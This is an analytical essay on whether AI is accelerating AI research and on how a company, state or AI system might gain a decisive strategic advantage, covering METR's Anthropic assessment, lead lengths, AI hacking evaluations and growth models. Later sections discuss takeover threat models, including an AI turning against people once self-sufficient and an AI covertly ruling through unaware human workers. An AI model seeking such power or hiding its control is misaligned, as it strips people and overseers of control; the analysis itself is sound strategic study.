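METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November 2026. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

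Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Most of the public evidence for this comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted about equally well.

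The figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although staff described "signs of life".

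Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the METR team found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes details of possible bottlenecks, which would be directly relevant to the compute objection. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers cannot verify that judgment without the missing details.

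METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. One member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disputed Anthropic's public report from August, which said AI was speeding up the company's research by less than a factor of two. After reading a private version that called a factor above two plausible, METR concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In a separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

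*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that a pseudonymous blogger began in 2024, offers another explanation for the doubling. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length. Hardly anyone attributed that speedup to AI systems doing research. Anthropic's scores show a similar change about a year later, perhaps because it took Anthropic longer to get the same benefit from reasoning models.

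This fits the public data well. It could also explain why the faster pace has lasted, since OpenAI's faster pace lasted too. METR agrees that AI was probably not the main cause at first, but its reasons for thinking AI has since become the main cause are in the material Anthropic removed. Public evidence is therefore stronger for the doubling than for the claim that AI caused most of it.

The result still surprised people who follow the subject closely. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

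### From a doubled pace to ten times the labour

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the finding matters more than it first appears. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up human researchers about tenfold. Her calculation has four steps.

| What is speeding up | Assumption | Estimated speed-up |
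|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR is right about the pace and about AI's role | 2 times |
| Software progress | Training compute keeps growing at its old rate | 2–3 times |
| Research labour, when the faster pace began | Labour and compute for experiments matter about equally | 4–9 times |
| Research labour now | Ideas have become harder to find since then | About 10 times |

If overall progress doubles while training compute contributes the same amount as before, the whole increase has to come from software. Suppose software and compute each used to contribute one unit of progress per year. Doubling the total from two units to four then requires three units from software, so software progress has to triple. If software was already responsible for two-thirds of progress, it has to speed up by 2.5 times. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 times because the size of the acceleration and AI's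 share of it are both uncertain.

Software research depends on compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, the speed of research is proportional to the square root of labour, so tripling the speed takes nine times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows no faster than before. Cotra therefore thinks AI has to provide a growing boost to keep progress at the new pace, and raises the estimate from nine times the labour to about ten.

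A tenfold gain in this sense means that each researcher gets as much done as if they had ten working days for every one that passes. This is a much larger gain than having ten times as many staff, since people in large teams get in each other's way. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* uses the same kind of definition and judges even a fourfold gain from Anthropic's Mythos model very unlikely.

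The result depends heavily on the starting figures. If the pace has risen by 1.4 times, and AI caused 80% of the increase, the same reasoning gives a labour gain of only 2.2 to 2.7 before the adjustment for harder ideas. The compute objection raises the estimate, because if extra labour is a poor substitute for chips, it takes more labour to explain the same acceleration. At an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of labour would make software progress 2.5 times as fast, so anyone who believes the bottleneck is that tight should doubt that AI caused the doubling.

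Kwa had estimated the gain by a different method in July. Anthropic reported that each contributor was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. If researchers used to spend half their time programming and AI helps with nothing else, their output is multiplied by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. He lowered his estimate to about 2.5 because AI may write longer code than necessary or code that isn't much needed. Anthropic also says in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain.

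Kwa estimates that a 3.5-fold gain in labour would be enough to double the pace of research. His figure is much lower than Cotra's, mainly because he doesn't treat training compute as a separate source of progress or adjust for ideas getting harder to find. Anthropic's models have also improved since July, but that improvement alone would have to explain a very large change in a few months.

Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff report a gain of about twelve times, close to her own estimate. This is weak support for her estimate because the figure comes from informal polls in which staff voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. People are also bad at judging how much AI speeds up their work. In an earlier METR experiment that Kwa describes, programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In a broader survey in May, METR (2026)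 found that people reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

A labour gain of two to ten times seems a fair reading of this evidence. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But we can't infer from the labour gain so far whether $r$ is above 1, and the pace of progress could double and then level off.

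### Benchmarks and real research

METR's finding is about well-specified tasks, and the gains might not carry over to messier research. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. Forecasters often rely on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. At an 80% success rate, Naam finds that horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as those from OpenAI's internal data on real work, and 41 times as long as those from Google's.

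OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations from benchmarks implied. This is a problem for both Cotra's model and Tadepalli's, which uses METR's time horizons to estimate how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. If horizons on real research are growing more slowly, the estimate of 3.45 for capability is too high. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR say these capabilities are also getting harder to measure, even in publicly available models.

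### Faster research and the size of the lead

AI is already changing research at some of the companies that build it, while its effect on most other work is still much smaller. This is roughly what we would expect if AI research were the first major kind of work to be automated. Automating AI research would barely show up in economic statistics, because so few people do it.

But METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and a decisive advantage depends on how a company compares with its rivals. If a company makes progress twice as fast as everyone else, its lead grows by a year's worth of its rivals' progress every year. If it is only 10% faster, its lead grows by about five weeks' worth a year. Rivals can also automate their research, learn from published work or hire away staff.

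So far, faster progress has changed which company leads, but no leader has become impossible to catch. According to nostalgebraist, OpenAI pulled ahead after its scores began rising faster in 2024, and Anthropic caught up by accelerating too. A company with $r$ well above 1 might be much harder to catch, especially if it kept its best models to itself. Even then, it would have a decisive advantage only if its lead in AI gave it the power to disarm states with nuclear weapons.

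## How large a lead in AI would be decisive?

People usually measure a lead in AI in months, but a lead of a few months doesn't by itself give power over a rival. A government or company would have to turn its lead into weapons that could disarm every other state, or into an economy so large that the others no longer mattered. An AI system acting for itself would also have to keep its chips and power stations running. These routes need very different amounts of time and machinery, so some could produce a decisive advantage before mass automation and others only after it.

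### How many months would be enough?

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that the future will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single AI project, or a single AI, would become able to take over the world.

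He bases his number on the history of war. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the world as it was thirty years earlier. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, once navies had iron-hulled steamships. His estimates also imply that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90% chance of beating the whole world of 1910. A thirty-year lead would therefore have been decisive, but nobody ever had one. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about sixteen weeks.

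A project could build up such a lead without discovering more than the rest of the world combined. In Kokotajlo's simple model, every project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones, so the project with the most secrets can use more discoveries than any other. He expected research to speed up much more than spying, because people and institutions would still be much the same. The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb four years after the United States, despite having spies inside the Manhattan Project. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project.

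Kokotajlo later withdrew part of this argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, because he had confused a lead in discoveries with a lead in time. A leader with 90 discoveries that its rivals lack is three years ahead if the rivals make 30 a year. If research then speeds up tenfold, the rivals need less than four months to make the same 90 discoveries, and the leader would need 900 such discoveries to stay three years ahead.

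He compares two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If most of the acceleration comes from a strong wind behind both cars, the gap in seconds shrinks. Similarly, a project that relies mainly on public research loses some of its lead in time as the whole field speeds up. Kokotajlo guessed that one company could still gain a decisive advantage if it did about 30% of the strategically important research itself.

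Faster progress also shortens the lead a project needs, so the correction is less damaging than it first looks. If the lead a project has and the lead it needs shrink in proportion, the odds stay roughly the same, and the outcome depends on how many discoveries a leader can keep secret. One reader suggested measuring the required lead in ideas from the start, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be better.

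### The gap in late 2026

The lag between closed AI models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how long AI secrets last. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can run the models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, close to Epoch AI's estimate of four months.

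The gap has narrowed in hacking too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that open-weight models lagged closed ones by six to ten months in its 2025 tests and by less in later ones. It warned that these results don't show whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps closed models have made since.

The 93-day gap that Raschka found is about 0.25 years, just below the bottom of Kokotajlo's range for a decisive lead, and Mozilla's figure is just inside that range. The bottom of the range applies only if progress is 100 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. If progress is ten times as fast, a decisive lead would be three years, about twelve times Raschka's gap.

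These figures can understate or overstate the leading company's lead. It may have much better models that it hasn't released, which would make its true lead longer. But its closest rival may well be another company with closed models, and that rival could be only weeks behind. Nothing in the public figures suggests that any company is years ahead.

### Disarming a nuclear power

The United States had a four-year lead in developing the atomic bomb, the most destructive weapon yet built. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. During those years the Soviet Union still tightened its hold on eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and the United States responded to the blockade with an airlift.

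The United States did not turn its long technical lead in nuclear weapons into world domination. Some people think it could have done so while it alone had the bomb but chose not to, in which case it had a decisive strategic advantage that it never used. But the American arsenal was very small at first, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of western Europe. A new weapon gives its inventor little power until factories have produced enough of it, and by the time the United States had a large arsenal, the Soviet Union had the bomb too.

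Several states have nuclear weapons, and some keep them on submarines that are difficult to find. For its lead to be decisive, a leader in AI would have to destroy these weapons before launch, shoot them down afterwards, or stop the launch orders from getting through. Even stopping 99% of a rival's warheads might not be enough, because if the rival had 500, five would still arrive. The leader also couldn't rehearse the attack against the real forces, so even a government with a very capable AI might not trust its plan.

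*On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* mentions advanced drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons and decisive cyberweapons as ways AI might bring military dominance. Cyberweapons are the most likely of these to provide an advantage while the rest of the economy still looks normal, because they need hardly any factories, unlike drone swarms.

AI's hacking ability has improved very quickly. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. No model had beaten even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network until April.

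The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network either, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The tests in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* included attacks on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

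Disarming a state is much harder than breaking into a company. Governments guard nuclear command systems much more closely than companies guard their networks, and a state that noticed an attack on those systems might launch its weapons while it still could. Defenders can also use AI to find and repair their weaknesses, and a three-month gap gives an attacker little time before similar tools are widely available. The results are strong evidence that AI can do serious damage through hacking, but only weak evidence that a leader in AI could use it to escape nuclear retaliation.

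### Would rivals allow it?

A rival might attack before the leader was ready. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would sabotage any project that seemed close to giving another state control of the world. It might start with covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. They call the resulting stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power does not attack because the other could destroy it in return.

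If they are right, a large lead can be more dangerous to its holder than a small one, because rivals have more reason to act against a project that is about to win than against one that is slightly ahead.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect, though. A missile launch is easy to detect, but rivals would have to judge from outside how close an AI project was to success. If AI systems were doing most of the research inside one company, the crucial progress might happen in a few months with little outward sign. Sabotage might only delay the project if its staff and knowledge survived. A government would also have to be willing to bomb another nuclear power's territory based on a forecast of AI progress.

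The threat of sabotage is most convincing when the leader needs years of visible construction. Rivals can use satellites to watch a country build drone factories or a huge missile defence system, but they would find it much harder to spot a better hacking system in time.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might avoid a fight by becoming so rich that nobody could compete with it. Forethought argues this is possible if growth becomes superexponential, meaning the growth rate keeps rising. At present, more output doesn't directly produce more workers, but once AI and robots can do both mental and physical work, a country can spend its output on more of them, which then produce more output.

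Forethought illustrates this with the equation

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's output at the start, $t$ is time and $k$ is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is $kY$, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. Output would reach infinity at $t = 1/(kY_0)$, which is impossible, so the equation can only describe the period before some physical limit takes over.

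Suppose two economies have sizes 60 and 40, and $k$ is such that the larger one starts by growing 5% a year. It would then reach its limit in twenty years. The smaller one would start at 3.3% a year and reach its limit in thirty.

| Time elapsed | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 40 | 1.5 |
| 10 years (half of the way to the leader's limit) | 120 | 60 | 2 |
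| 18 years (nine-tenths) | 600 | 100 | 6 |
| 19.8 years (99%) | 6,000 | 118 | 51 |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the ratio would have stayed at 1.5. Here it changes slowly for a decade and then very quickly. At nine-tenths of the way, the leader's economy is growing 50% a year, so the leader pulls away only after its own economy has changed drastically.

#### Trade

In the equation, each country relies only on its own resources. If countries trade, the relevant economy is the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, and the countries that produce the rest could trade with one another and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must therefore start with more than half of world output.

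Forethought thinks the leader in AI could reach that level. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70% of world output. (An eightfold rise in the ratio of American output to everyone else's, from 1:3 to 8:3, would give it 73%.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of the world's output.

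#### Self-sufficiency

No country makes everything it needs. Advanced chips depend on specialised companies in several countries, including the Dutch machine maker ASML. Forethought supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. A country with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards, and could negotiate favourable terms by threatening to stop trading.

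That reply depends on everyone losing equally. If the leader's output fell from 60 to 20 while the follower's fell from 40 to 27, the follower would become the larger economy and, by the same equation, pull away. Even an equal loss would cause a long delay if it came early. In the example above, cutting both economies to a third would push back the leader's limit from twenty years away to sixty, unless output recovered. Forethought points out that the loss might last only weeks if economies were already doubling every few weeks, but by then the transformation would be well under way.

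#### Copying

Of the ways a lead could shrink, Forethought takes copying most seriously. Countries that are behind can imitate technology that the leader had to invent, as Japan and China did when they grew faster than the United States in the twentieth century. AI may be especially easy to imitate. According to Forethought, OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 made it much easier for others to build similar systems, even though the company revealed little more than a graph. When a company sells access to a model, others can also train their own models on its answers.

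Commercial incentives are another reason to expect technology to spread. If American companies had abundant machine intelligence, they could earn the most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials around the world. A German manufacturer might use an American AI to learn how to build better robots, and those robots would then be in Germany. Banning such sales would cost American companies a great deal of money and might lead their customers to buy from Chinese competitors.

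Forethought therefore concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying it. It thinks the United States and its allies would be the most likely to try, by extending today's export controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in the United States might also try. Preventing copying looks difficult because open-weight models are only a short time behind the leading models, although chips are harder to copy than software.

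Members of a winning bloc might also worry about the precedent. If 51 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can outgrow the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country could use its government to prevent a split.

#### Companies and space

A single company has a harder task. In Forethought's calculation, it would have to acquire $1 trillion of machinery that could reproduce itself, then double that machinery every month for nine months to reach $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion in the rest of the world. Forethought originally expected such machinery to double about once a year soon after AGI, so the same growth would take nine years. It now considers faster doubling more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software comes first. But the company would still have to keep its lead in AI throughout, and its government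 would have to let this happen.

Space could make an economic lead permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so whoever captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined. But a country with 60% of world output might capture only 60% of that energy, unless arriving first gives a large advantage.

### RAND's decisive economic advantage

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks when an economic lead widens by itself and when it fades. He models a leading bloc and a following bloc. The leader can have better AI, use AI more widely in its economy, or have more hardware to run it on. He calls these the technology, deployment and hardware gaps, and expresses each as the logarithm of the ratio between the two blocs, so a gap of zero means they are equal.

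The gaps affect one another. Better technology encourages wider use, and wider use produces experience that improves the technology. Both raise income, which pays for more hardware. Scarce hardware limits how widely a bloc can use its AI. Copying and investment by the follower tend to close all the gaps.

If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the technology gap $x$ and deployment gap $z$ change as follows:

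$$\dot{x} = \lambda_x x + \beta z, \qquad \dot{z} = \rho x + \lambda_z z$$

The number $\lambda_x$ is the rate at which the technology gap grows or shrinks by itself. If it is negative, the gap closes as the follower catches up, and at −0.14 it halves in five years. If it is positive, the gap widens because better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it. The number $\lambda_z$ is the same rate for the deployment gap, and Sytsma assumes it is always negative. The number $\beta$ is how much the leader learns from using AI, and $\rho$ is how much improvements in technology increase its use.

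Even when the gaps in technology and deployment would each close on their own, they can keep each other open if $\beta\rho$ is greater than $\lambda_x\lambda_z$. Suppose both $\lambda$s are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The lead fades if $\beta$ and $\rho$ are both 0.1, which makes $\beta\rho$ 0.01, but grows if both are 0.3, which makes it 0.09. In the second case, a leader that starts 1.5 times ahead in both technology and deployment would be about 2.3 times ahead after seven years, 5 times after fourteen and 27 times after twenty-one.

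Sytsma describes two regimes, one in which the follower catches up and one in which the lead widens until the follower can do little about it. Sytsma calls the second a decisive economic advantage. A hardware shortage can slow the leader, but it can also protect the leader if higher income lets the leader build capacity faster than anyone else.

#### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with different combinations of assumptions. The follower was on course to catch up in 20–24% of them, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In another 39–62%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's within twenty years. In the rest, the lead was growing slowly, and after twenty years the leader was on average about 30% richer than the follower.

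These shares are not probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the simulations. Sytsma drew $\lambda_x$ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the simulations started with a self-reinforcing technology gap, which in this model is enough on its own to make the lead grow. Roughly 78% of those simulations reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others, so they make up 96% of all the simulations that reached it. Someone who gave a self-reinforcing gap a 20% chance, and accepted all of Sytsma's other ranges, would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time rather than half the time.

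The top of the range for $\lambda_x$ depends on a guess about how much the follower can copy. Sytsma assumes that a quarter of the leader's extra software progress remains out of the follower's reach. If only a twentieth remained out of reach, the top of the range would be about 0.1 instead of 0.5, and only a quarter of the simulations would start with a self-reinforcing gap. Copying therefore matters as much here as in Forethought's argument.

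The cause of the lead also affects what a follower can do about it. Sytsma tested a package of measures that slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware, starting once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases without a self-reinforcing technology gap, but in only about 12% of cases with one. Acting earlier generally helped more than acting forcefully later. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a shorter article about the same simulations, gives a median time to the hundredfold gap of about ten years with a self-reinforcing technology gap and 14.5 years without one.

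The model assumes that AI can replace human labour perfectly, that it works as intended, and that nobody loses control of it or misuses it. The results therefore don't apply to a leader that loses control of its AI, which a rush to get ahead might make more likely. The model also leaves out alliances and third countries.

#### Can wealth buy dominance?

Sytsma leaves open whether an economic lead would bring military power. A hundredfold lead in output would at least pay for a lot of military hardware. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, the follower would have to spend its entire output for ten years to match one year of that spending.

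But North Korea suggests that wealth alone is not enough. The American economy is many hundreds of times larger than North Korea's, yet the United States has not disarmed it, and any attempt would risk a nuclear attack on American allies. A vastly richer country could still build better defences than anyone can today, and it could probably get its way in many disputes without fighting. But it would have a decisive strategic advantage only once it had used its wealth to acquire the means to survive or prevent retaliation.

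### An AI that still needs people

In the AI 2027 scenario, the AI turns against people only once it can survive without them. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, discusses when AI could become self-sufficient, or able to maintain itself and keep expanding if every human died. To do this, it would need to run the mines, chip factories and power plants, and repair whatever broke.

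Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots, gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty. They disagree partly about how quickly factories could produce capable, durable robots, and partly about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee suspects that if every worker in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by experiment.

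Self-sufficiency seems necessary for an AI to drive humanity extinct and survive. Such a takeover therefore couldn't happen until machines could do most of the physical work in a modern economy. People might still have their jobs then, because machines can be capable of work before they are deployed to do it, but enough robots would have to exist to replace them.

Cotra allows that a superintelligent AI might skip the long process of building ordinary robots by directing people and robots in laboratories to develop tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee thinks developing these machines could itself take decades.

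#### Ruling through people

An AI may not need to replace people if it can control them. Cotra suggests a weaker milestone in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do unskilled work under an AI's direction. Lee agrees this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He thinks it would take tens of millions of people rather than a few thousand, since somebody would have to be at each mine and telephone pole. He hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

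An AI could hold power while still depending on human workers, just as dictators have always depended on farmers and soldiers. The workers might not even realise that an AI was in charge. Most employees already follow instructions without knowing much about who set the company's goals, and an AI that controlled a government or a few large companies could give its orders through ordinary managers. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo imagines a company, already controlled by its own AI, taking over the American government through lobbying and activism rather than war.

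An AI that depended on human workers would still be vulnerable. If enough of them found out what it was doing and refused to work, it would lose its chips and electricity, so it would have to keep them loyal or unaware for years. If it controlled only one government, other nuclear powers could also resist. It could gain a decisive advantage this way only if it controlled every major power, or controlled one that could disarm the others. Even without robots, however, it could take over enough of one country's institutions to make the takeover very hard to reverse.

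### Before or after automation?

| Route | What it needs besides better AI | When it could come |
|---|---|---|
| Disabling rivals' weapons by hacking | Access to closely guarded systems | Before mass automation |
| Disarming rivals with new weapons | Factories, and time to build | Before, with a lead of years; otherwise during or after |
| Outgrowing the world | Machines that do most physical work, and limits on copying | After |
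| An AI ruling through people | Continued obedience in every major power | Before |
| An AI replacing people | Self-sufficient industry | After, unless it invents a shortcut |

The length of the lead matters most for new weapons. A country can already build missiles and drones with human workers, so it doesn't have to wait for mass automation. But if its lead in AI lasts only three or four months, rivals will have similar designs before its factories have produced many weapons. For the lead to be decisive, it would have to last several years, or production would have to be fast enough that a few months suffice. Faster production would probably require automating much of industry first.

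With leads as short as those of late 2026, a decisive advantage before mass automation would have to come mainly from things an AI can do without building much, such as hacking and persuasion. AI has become much better at hacking this year, but nobody has shown that AI hacking could neutralise a nuclear arsenal. A company or state with a much longer secret lead would have more options.

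## Why might ordinary work be automated first, and is it happening?

Mass automation would come first if AI took over most ordinary jobs before it set off an explosion in research or gave anyone the means to disarm a rival. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) argues for this order. Epoch AI thinks research contributes less to growth, and is harder to automate, than the leaders of several AI companies believe. Those leaders, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, expect AI to benefit people mainly by speeding up research and development (R&D), such as work on curing diseases.

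### What research adds to growth

US output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of that to research by private firms. Epoch AI adds roughly the same amount for public research, which costs less but has more widespread benefits. Private and public research together explain about a fifth of the growth. Around half came from giving each worker more machines and buildings, and most of the rest came from things like better management and learning on the job.

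This probably understates research's contribution, since firms buy new equipment partly because inventions make it worth buying. In the standard growth model, a lasting gain of 0.4 points from research eventually adds about 0.67 points once investment catches up (0.4 divided by 0.6, Epoch AI's figure for labour's weight in output). Research would still explain only about a third of the growth.

Epoch AI also compares how much economic output rises with more labour and with more research. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, and a 1% increase in research raises it by about a fifth as much. Doubling all labour would therefore raise output by about 52%, and doubling research would raise it by about 9%. Even if research were responsible for all technical progress, as some economists assume, doubling it would raise output by only about 23%.

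Firms also have more to gain from automating ordinary work than from automating research. The United States spends about twenty times as much on labour overall as on research labour. A company that invents something also keeps only part of the benefit, because others learn from it. This gives the company less reason to use its AI for research than it would have if it kept the full benefit to society.

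### What a research job involves

Research may also be harder to automate than it looks. O*NET, an American database of occupations, lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and Epoch AI judged that only six of them, such as writing grant applications, need reasoning alone. The other eight include preparing tissue samples, operating electron microscopes and handling toxic materials safely. Only one of the five tasks that O*NET ranks as most important needs reasoning alone.

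An AI that could do the whole job would have to do manual work, coordinate with colleagues and keep a long project on track. Epoch AI argues that such an AI could also do the work of shop staff, estate agents and IT support, and that firms would have automated many of those jobs before such an AI existed.

The essay also gives a version of the compute objection to an explosion in AI research. In American manufacturing, the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is about 0.7. Epoch AI calculates that if labour and experiments were as hard to substitute for each other in AI research, the explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times as efficient.

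Epoch AI therefore predicts "highly disruptive waves of automation" before any explosion in growth or science. AI would take over more and more tasks over several years or even decades, causing large, obvious job losses and a profound change in public opinion. Growth would speed up later, perhaps to ten times today's rate or more, mainly because the AI workforce had become so large. If so, voters and governments would have a long, public warning before AI could upset the balance of power.

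### Value and order

Epoch AI could be right about growth but wrong about what comes first, because economic value isn't the same as strategic value. A country might add more to its output by automating its call centres than by automating the work of the few thousand people who design its weapons and hacking tools, but its rivals would worry much more about the weapons.

How much an economy spends on a kind of work also doesn't determine when it is automated. AI companies choose what to train their systems for, and they have good reasons to start with their own work. They understand it, have years of records of it, and don't need a regulator's permission to change how they do it. Their researchers are highly paid, so an AI that costs too much to replace a clerk might still be worth using in place of a researcher. Failures are also unusually tolerable in research, unlike in surgery, because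 one excellent idea can make up for nine bad ones.

Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Agents Now Accelerate the Lab's Own Research*, relays OpenAI's report that its coding agents put in 3.1 workdays for every human workday. This measures effort rather than results, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a person's. Still, a bank or a hospital is unlikely to have a ratio as high.

The example of the medical scientist doesn't apply well to AI research, because AI researchers don't work with tissue samples. Epoch AI's point about long projects and coordination is more relevant, but AI can speed up research a great deal before it can do either well. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has already happened there, while people still direct the most important work.

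### Young workers in exposed jobs

If large-scale automation had begun, it should show up in payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month, and sorts occupations into five groups by how exposed their tasks are to AI language models.

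Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from 15% lower in July 2025.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. In the two most exposed groups, employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10%. Young people fell behind because firms hired fewer of them, not because more of them quit or were dismissed. Little of the adjustment came through basic pay.

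The declines in employment are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. This is the study's best evidence that AI is partly responsible, since higher interest rates or a shift to remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern.

Education is a more serious alternative explanation. The table compares the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, using data from firms that ADP has followed since 2018.

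| What the estimate allows for | Relative change in employment, ages 22–25 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Exposure to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Working from home | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for education halves the gap, and the rest could be due to chance. Exposed occupations employ many graduates, so a general slump in graduate hiring could produce much of the gap without AI. But AI might have caused that slump, because it is especially good at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

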